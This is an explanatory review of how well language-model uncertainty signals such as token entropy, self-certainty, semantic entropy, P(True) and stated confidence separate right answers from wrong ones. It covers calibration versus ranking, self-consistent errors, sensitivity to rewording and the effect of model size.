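# Does a language model's uncertainty track the quality of its answers, and how does model size matter?

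## What is an uncertainty signal, and what would it mean for it to track answer quality?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, so we can see how probable an answer's wording was and how probable the alternatives were. An uncertainty signal is a single number that describes how unsure the model is of its answer. It can be computed from these probabilities, by sampling the model several times to see whether the answers agree, or by asking the model how confident it is.

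Such signals are label-free, meaning they can be computed without a correct answer, a human rating or an outside checker. This makes them easy to obtain and useful where an answer key is missing. A system can withhold the answers with the highest uncertainty, or generate eight answers and keep the most certain one. Since 2025, several groups have also used a model's own certainty as the reward in its training. All of these uses assume that more certain answers tend to be better, although a model can also be certain of a wrong answer.

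### Next-token probabilities

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. For each position, the network gives every token in its fixed vocabulary a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Software draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this sampling, the same question can produce different answers. To control the randomness, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the top one each time.

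A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The open models in the studies below range from 270 million to 123 billion parameters. A "mixture of experts" model has two sizes, its total parameters and the smaller number it uses for each token. Google's Gemma 4-26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters in total and uses about 4 billion for each token.

Write $x$ for the question and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the $n$ tokens of the answer. The simplest signal is the log-probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens:

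$$\text{LogP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole sequence has probability 0.36 and the average log-probability is −0.34. An average nearer zero means more certainty. Dividing by the number of tokens $n$ keeps long answers from looking doubtful merely for being long, since each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by another factor below one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that this correction has some empirical success but little theory behind it. The negative of the average log-probability is called surprisal, and perplexity is the exponential of surprisal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, list the average log-probability among training rewards under the confusing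 name "trajectory-level entropy", although it uses only the tokens that the model wrote.

Token entropy uses the whole distribution instead. With $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at position $t$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Low entropy means that the probability sits on few tokens. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a different summary of the same distributions. Self-certainty is the average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one, in which all $V$ tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

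$$\text{SC} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

High self-certainty means the model is certain. An example with one position and a made-up vocabulary of four tokens shows how the two measures behave. Both are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Next-token distribution | Token entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 |
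| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.430 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.075 |
| 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.136 | 4.105 |

The signals agree through the third row, with entropy falling and self-certainty rising as the distribution sharpens. The fourth row keeps the same most likely token at the same probability and only redistributes the remaining probability among the other tokens, but self-certainty doubles while entropy hardly changes. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens that almost never occur contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and most tokens in a real vocabulary of many thousands are very improbable at any given step. The two signals can therefore rank the same answers differently.

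Log-probability can diverge from both. If the sampled token in the third row is one of the tokens with probability 0.01, its log-probability is −4.6, which makes it very surprising, but the entropy at that position is still only 0.168, which indicates confidence.

### Several samples, or a direct question

A second family of signals ignores the distributions and looks at what comes out of repeated sampling. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call these ensemble-based, as against certainty-based signals such as entropy. Sample $N$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ to one question. The agreement behind an answer $a$ is its share of the samples:

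$$\text{Agreement}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is one for a match and zero otherwise. If five of eight samples give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the agreement for 12 is 5/8, or 0.625. Majority voting selects 12, which can also be used in training as a pseudo-label, an answer the model supplies in place of the correct one.

Counting matches works for numbers and multiple choice. It fails for sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings. For this case Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and puts two of them in the same group when each logically implies the other, a judgment they delegate to a language model. It then adds up the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

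$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can be used to estimate $P(c)$. This would give 0.90 nats for the eight samples above. Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used this counting version on GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. They designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and say it does not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Low temperature causes a related problem for every signal in this family, because samples drawn at zero temperature agree regardless of the question.

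The remaining two signals come from asking the model a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Their signal, which they named P(True), is the probability of the option "true" in the model's next-token distribution. Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence, is a cruder signal that the model generates as text, such as "85 out of 100".

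### Calibration and discrimination

Testing whether an uncertainty signal tracks answer quality requires an answer key, even though computing the signal does not. Most tests measure quality as correctness, because right and wrong are easy to score. Two quite different results could count as tracking.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual share of right answers. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, a calibrated signal has 80% right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $I_b$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

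$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(I_b)-\text{conf}(I_b)\big|$$

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

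Six invented answers, three of them right, are enough to pull the measures apart.

| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | no | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.465 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same limiting case, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, to explain why it reports AUROC alongside ECE. Signal B assigns near-certainty to answers that are wrong half the time, but it still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

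Signals from real models can have similar calibration errors but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On a Llama model, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports almost equal calibration errors for stated confidence and P(True), 0.170 and 0.161. Their AUROCs were 0.510 and 0.673, so only P(True) was much use for separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among samples and a signal from inside the network. Their calibration errors were between 0.036 and 0.043 and statistically indistinguishable, although the figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. Resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, was more than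 twice as high for agreement as for stated confidence.

Bad calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Refitting the confidence scale on a separate set of questions cut these errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. Such refitting can't improve the weak AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, because rescaling confidence doesn't change the order of the answers.

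The refit requires labels, meaning known correct answers. An entropy of 0.94 nats is not a probability that an answer is correct, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* against reading entropy or surprisal that way without further calibration. A label-free signal can rank answers on its own, but turning that ranking into trustworthy percentages generally takes labels. Discrimination therefore matters more for the uses at issue here.

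### Which questions, or which answer?

AUROC is also ambiguous because the right and wrong answers in a pair may belong to different questions. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A signal that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it also has a high AUROC of 0.95 over all answers. But it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't distinguish that question's right answers from its wrong ones.

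An uncertainty signal can be used to rank across questions or within a question. Ranking across questions means finding the questions that the model will probably get wrong. Abstention requires this, because the system has to know when to decline, but it doesn't require knowing which candidate answer is best. Ranking within a question means finding the better answers among several to the same question. Selection and training require this, so a signal that only identifies hard questions doesn't help with selection or training.

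Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how well a model's certainty ranks answers to the same question and how well it ranks different questions. They tested five open models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Within questions, they computed an AUROC for each question that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged the results. Across questions, they took pairs and checked whether the question with the higher average certainty also had the larger share of right answers. Self-certainty scored 0.615 within questions and 0.733 across them, where chance is 0.5 for both.

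Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions. The across-question test includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart, while the within-question test has to leave them out. When Zhou and colleagues restricted both tests to questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, the gap for self-certainty shrank until it was no longer statistically clear. The warning about pooled figures still applies. In their data, 99% of all right–wrong pairs joined answers to different questions, so an AUROC over all pairs is nearly a measure of question difficulty. One of their signals, the difference between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token, had an AUROC of 0.799 when pooled and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. Many published AUROCs are pooled, so they are weak evidence of how useful a signal is for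 selection or training.

Calibration is also a poor guide to how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four signals on nine models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, after rescaling each signal to its best calibration. A stated yes-or-no confidence had the lowest calibration error, 0.005, but ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True) had a higher error, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly.

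Judging a signal by the success of a method built on it is also risky. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a vote weighted by certainty in which four of five samples share a wrong answer. If the right sample has certainty 2 and the others have certainty 1 each, the signal ranks the samples perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces attempts, and an update makes attempts with a high reward more probable. Most label-free training uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each training question, the policy writes a group of answers, called rollouts; Zhang and colleagues used eight per question. Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which GRPO converts into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using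 the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, within limits that keep the policy from changing too much at once. With an answer key, the reward is typically 1 or 0. Label-free training uses an uncertainty signal instead. If four rollouts have self-certainty 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to all four scores, as an easier question might, leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO discards whatever the signal contains about the difficulty of questions. Shrinking the differences a thousandfold, to 2.001, 2, 2 and 1.999, also leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO will therefore push as hard on a trivial difference in certainty as on a large one, whether or not the difference is related to correctness.

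### Whose uncertainty?

A model can compute log-probability or entropy for an answer it did not write. The reader, meaning the model whose uncertainty the signal measures, can therefore be either the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Usually it is the model that wrote the answer, so in training the policy's reward depends on its own uncertainty. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, call such rewards self-referential and warn that they reinforce the model's errors when it is confidently wrong.

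Alternatively, the uncertainty signal can come from a second model that reads the finished answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) applies this method to writers and readers of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The reader generates no text. It processes the question and answer in one pass, producing a next-token distribution at every position. These distributions give two measures, the reader's surprise (how improbable it rates the answer's tokens) and its entropy at the same positions. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Llama is confident, so its own distribution does not reveal the error, but Qwen2.5-7B, as the reader, assigns the token "1942" a low probability.

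As in the four-token example, the reader's surprise can be high while its entropy is low, because it may assign high probability to a different token. Gorbett and Jana use "cross-model entropy" for the reader's entropy, while Gorbett and Shirazi use the same term for the reader's surprise. A separate reader also has its own errors and habits. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that low surprise means the answer looks ordinary to the reader, and a wrong answer in a familiar style can look ordinary too.

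## How well does uncertainty separate right answers from wrong ones?

Any link between certainty and correctness has to come from training. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts a network's parameters on a huge body of text to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is lowest when the probability equals the true frequency, so it penalises both too much and too little confidence. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "Paris" 70% of the time and with "Lyon" otherwise. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.76.

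On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, such as A or B, so accurate next-token probabilities are also accurate probabilities for the answers. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that these probabilities were well calibrated, and researchers still cite their paper for the idea that a model's uncertainty is informative. Later work found that calibration is often lost during the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It also found that P(True), the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct, separates right answers from wrong ones much better in some models than in others. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives AUROCs for P(True) of 0.61 to 0.75 on Llama-2-7B but only 0.40 to 0.60 on Falcon-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size.

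The measurements below all come from models that nobody was training on the signal.

### From tokens to whole answers

Most answers are several tokens long and can be phrased in many ways, so accurate token probabilities don't obviously give accurate probabilities for an answer's meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain when we should expect them to. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where the share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

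Their argument starts from a model that fails this test. Say its top answer has 70% of the probability on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss with a simple rule: whenever the top answer has probability 0.7, move some probability from every phrasing of it to the other answers. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, moving the top answer from $c$ to $a$ reduces the average loss by

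$$a\log\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

This is 0.023 nats in the example and zero only when $a=c$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rule of this kind can lower its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining has already found any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so miscalibration should persist only where the correcting rule is hard to learn. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, a model has to start by adjusting the first token, so it needs to estimate the distribution of its own answers before writing any of them. This estimate doesn't have to identify the correct answer. They prove that a small addition to the network could apply the rule if such estimates were available throughout the answer, but not that training would find it.

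A base model, which has only been pretrained, should therefore be calibrated when it answers straight away. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working first, can break calibration because the final answer is hard to predict before the working is written. Reinforcement learning and preference training can also break it because they don't minimise cross-entropy.

More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely support this. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral-7B help to isolate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, still with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO),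 which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Writing out their reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) mentions BaseCal, a method that uses signals from base models, which are better calibrated, to calibrate the confidence of post-trained models.

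The theory assigns each question one confidence, that of its most frequent answer. It gives a reason to expect confidence to rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, but much less reason to expect it to identify the right answer among different answers to the same question.

### How large the difference is

The difference in uncertainty between right and wrong answers can be statistically significant but too small to act on. *L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) measured token entropy while Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, answered 500 reading-comprehension questions. Entropy averaged 1.72 nats for right answers and 2.20 for wrong ones (p < 0.001). The gap of 0.48 nats is less than half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44).

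If both sets of entropies follow bell curves with that spread, the curves overlap by about 83% and the AUROC is about 0.62. The same approximation can be used to estimate how well a system would separate right answers from wrong ones if it flagged every answer above an entropy threshold as doubtful.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 nats | 90% | 80% |
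| 1.96 nats | 59% | 41% |
| 3.12 nats | 20% | 10% |

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. The middle threshold flags 15 of the 25 wrong answers but also 31 of the 75 right ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged answers are right.

Voloshyn used such a threshold to decide when to retrieve more text. The model first answers from a short summary, and the system retrieves further passages only if entropy is high. Retrieving passages for every question gave 79.8% accuracy. A threshold of 1.5 nats skipped 46% of the retrievals but lowered accuracy to 71.6%, a net loss of about 18 right answers per 100 retrievals skipped. A threshold of 0.5 nats skipped only 8%, on the questions where the model was most certain, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points, a net loss of 20 per 100 skipped. Skipping retrieval was therefore no safer when the model was most certain, although that loss rate rests on a net difference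 of only eight answers. Voloshyn bases the claim that entropy is a reliable signal on a small p-value, which shows only that the averages differ.

### Which signal separates best?

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten signals on eleven models, whose published sizes run from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Token probability averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.84 on PopQA (factual questions). P(True) scored 0.73 and 0.80, so which of the two signals does better depends on the questions. Stated confidence was weaker on both, at 0.64 and 0.66.

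Another of the ten, P(IK), short for "I know", is a classifier that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. It learns from labelled examples to predict whether the model will answer correctly, using the network's internal state at the end of the question. It doesn't use the answer, yet it scored 0.68 and 0.82, almost the same as token probability. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a signal containing only each question's chance of being answered correctly scored 0.83, so question difficulty alone could account for scores of this size.

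Stated confidence does better in reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought during post-training. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and the average of the two, but did not test any signal based on token probabilities. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer.

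| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, agreement and stated confidence together separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement sorts the questions into two groups and leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals' rankings of the questions differed most when there were few samples, which is when combining them helped most.

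Long reasoning seems to make agreement between samples a weaker signal of correctness. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones markedly worse at high effort, while stated confidence stayed strong. Within one long chain of thought, the model may already try and discard the alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between samples. Uncertainty is also a weaker signal in some subjects than the averages suggest. On law questions, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.574.

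### Confident errors

Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy misses errors the model repeats every time. Every other signal discussed here can miss them too. Ten samples that all name Sydney as the capital of Australia have full agreement and zero semantic entropy, just as ten samples of "Canberra" would. Pretraining does not prevent this, because it trains the model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues say that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

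In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well three label-free signals separated right answers from two kinds of error in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's zero-temperature answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The other kind of error varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two sets of factual questions.

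| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best signal to the worst, mostly falling below chance. Some of that drop is built into the test, which selects errors where all the samples agree. Samples for right answers sometimes disagree, so semantic entropy can rate those answers as more uncertain than these errors. The drop in the other two signals is more informative because neither measures agreement between samples. P(True) holds up best, perhaps because the model judges an answer instead of producing it again.

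The best signal therefore depends on how many of the errors are self-consistent. Averaged over the models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, while P(True) had 0.79 and 0.66. Semantic entropy has the higher overall AUROC if a fifth of all errors are self-consistent (0.80 against 0.76), but P(True) does if half are (0.73 against 0.67). The two are equal when about a third of errors are self-consistent. Larger models may well exceed that share, since Tan and colleagues found that mainly the varying errors become rarer with size.

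Differences in this mix may be one reason benchmarks disagree. In models that process audio, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds that semantic entropy and P(True) generally outperform token entropy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that token-level signals score higher on AUROC.

Shared misconceptions account for only some confident errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The larger model would avoid some of these errors anyway because it is more accurate, but the small overlap suggests that many confident errors are specific to one model.

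In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that detection methods measure consistency rather than correctness. They ran 16 older models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, varying the prompts in many ways, such as shuffling the options. They then tested whether four detection scores, including perplexity and entropy, differed between right and wrong answers, and between stable answers, which stayed the same across the variations, and unstable ones, which changed. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, most errors were stable. All four scores separated stable answers from unstable ones there, but none significantly separated right from wrong. On the other two main benchmarks, three of the four scores did separate right from wrong, so the paper's conclusion fits questions about misconceptions better than questions in general.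 The test also compares one pair of averages per model, so it can't show how well a score ranks individual answers.

Published results may also overstate how well detection works, because some benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and such replies are easy to detect. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers after separating admitted uncertainty from confident errors. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than admitted uncertainty, which users can recognize without a detector.

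Kim and colleagues also divided the confident errors by whether rewording the prompt or changing the sampling ever produced the right answer. Errors that no variation corrected were the hardest to detect, and signals from inside the network detected them better than signals from the output. Tan and colleagues likewise got better results from classifiers trained on the network's internal state, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors from the same question set. Training those classifiers requires correct answers as labels.

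### Changes of wording

If an uncertainty signal measures how likely an answer is to be right, rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave the signal nearly unchanged. Ganesh and colleagues have the clearest evidence that rewording often does change it. They paraphrased the text of one benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, and had each model choose the option with the lowest perplexity, so uncertainty determined the choice. The chosen option changed on roughly 37% to 47% of questions, while overall accuracy typically varied by only about one percentage point. This measure counts a question if any two wordings lead to different choices, so it rises with the number of wordings. They also didn't check that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning. Even so, choices on individual questions changed much more than overall accuracy did.

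Xia and colleagues found much more stability, but they reworded only the instruction, not the question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning across ten such versions, token probability typically changed by 0.05 or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stated confidence by 0.01 or 0.02.

A signal that never changes is perfectly stable but can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so Xia and colleagues also measured how much more a signal differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For token probability, the difference was 0.17 on SciQ and 0.20 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True) and only 0.03 and 0.07 for stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore barely changes when a model gives a different answer to the same question, which makes it a poor basis for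 choosing between the two answers. Xia and colleagues left out sampling-based signals because their measures already compare several samples.

The way a prompt asks for confidence also matters. Del and colleagues tried six ways of asking their reasoning models for their confidence, and the AUROC on mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. Elaborate requests to verify the work or reflect on certainty gave little or no benefit over just asking for a number.

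One remedy is to average over several wordings. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, for a method that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Averaging made the sets more stable under rewording, but most of the reduction in their size came from a small classifier that needs labelled examples. Other harmless changes can also affect the signal. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), estimates were largely stable under ordinary paraphrase but shifted when the same evidence appeared in a different order.

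## Does the signal improve as models grow?

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but published comparisons conflict on whether their uncertainty also becomes a better guide to which answers are correct. These comparisons use different signals, and many rely on calibration error, which can fall as a model becomes more accurate even if its confidence gets no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

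### Comparisons that favour larger models

The oldest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues cite three papers in which larger base models gave better-calibrated probabilities to the answer options. In one of them, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

Stated confidence followed a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested five models on eight datasets and found that stated confidence was better calibrated and predicted errors better in more capable models. But GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna were poorly calibrated, with an average calibration error above 0.377. Most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, possibly because the models had learned how people write about confidence.

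*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on SimpleQA (hard factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics), asking for an answer and a confidence on each question. The models include Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and gpt-oss, with 120 billion. Some of the others, such as GPT-4o, have no published size.

Their measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score or BAS, imagines a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold $t$. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and rejecting an answer earns nothing. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives an answer with confidence $s$ the score

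$$U(s)=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer costs 0.19 at confidence 0.5 and 3.62 at confidence 0.99, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average.

Among the models with known sizes, larger ones tended to have higher BAS and lower calibration error, but there were large exceptions. On AIME, GPT-4o was right more often than Mistral Small (11.7% of the time against 5.0%) but had a much worse BAS (−5.06 against −1.68). On SimpleQA, all twelve scores were negative, so a user who rejected every answer would have done better than one who relied on the stated confidences.

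The prompt affected BAS about as much as the choice of model did. Wu and colleagues also had five of the models list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most probable one. On SimpleQA, this raised BAS from −3.63 to −0.61 for Phi-4, one of the smaller models, and from −0.66 to −0.22 for gpt-oss, shrinking the gap between them from 2.97 to 0.39. Accuracy and the ranking of answers hardly changed, so most of the original gap came from how high the models' stated confidence was.

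### Comparisons that find little change

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) measured ranking instead of calibration. It tested five models on questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU (academic subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The models ranged from Ministral-3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, to gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. GPT-4.1 was right about twice as often as Ministral, but its uncertainty was usually no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

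| Signal | Questions | AUROC, Ministral-3-3B | AUROC, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | TruthfulQA | 0.572 | 0.708 |
| P(True) | MMLU | 0.669 | 0.622 |
| P(True) | MedMCQA | 0.652 | 0.639 |
| Average log-probability | TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Average log-probability | MMLU | 0.631 | 0.592 |
| Average log-probability | MedMCQA | 0.696 | 0.670 |

Kapikiran and colleagues also tried seven other ways of computing confidence, most of which had the model compare or judge four of its own samples. They found that AUROC for the best method on each model and dataset stayed in a narrow band regardless of model size. For the two models in the table, the band runs from 0.62 to 0.74, which is wide enough to hide a moderate effect of size. The five models also come from different families, so they differ in training as well as size.

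AUROCs are also hard to compare between models because each model is scored on its own errors. Larger models mainly make fewer of the errors that vary between samples, so a larger share of their remaining errors are the repeated ones that Tan and colleagues found harder to detect. The signal could therefore improve somewhat without the AUROC rising. However, someone using the larger model still needs the signal to detect the errors that remain.

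Xia and colleagues found that calibration and AUROC mostly improved with size in models with published sizes of 7 to 123 billion parameters. The trend was weak, and the improvement was smaller than earlier work suggested, perhaps because earlier papers each examined only one or two signals. Larger models' stated confidence was also steadier when the wording changed, but it did not consistently change more when the meaning of the answer changed.

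Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among samples did not become better calibrated with scale in base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers rarely publish their training data and computing budgets, and found that accuracy was unrelated to calibration error.

This fits their theory, which requires a model to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers but does not directly involve size. They tested that requirement on five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) by training a small add-on for each to predict the model's own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted poorly, calibration was also poor. This happened mostly when the models wrote out their reasoning, but also with the smallest model, so very small models may fail the requirement on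 some tasks.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied long texts instead of answers. They had base models of 410 million to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' token entropy on this text with their average loss on text written by people. The two should be equal, but entropy rose as the generated text grew longer. This is probably because models occasionally sample a rare token, which makes the following text stranger and harder to predict.

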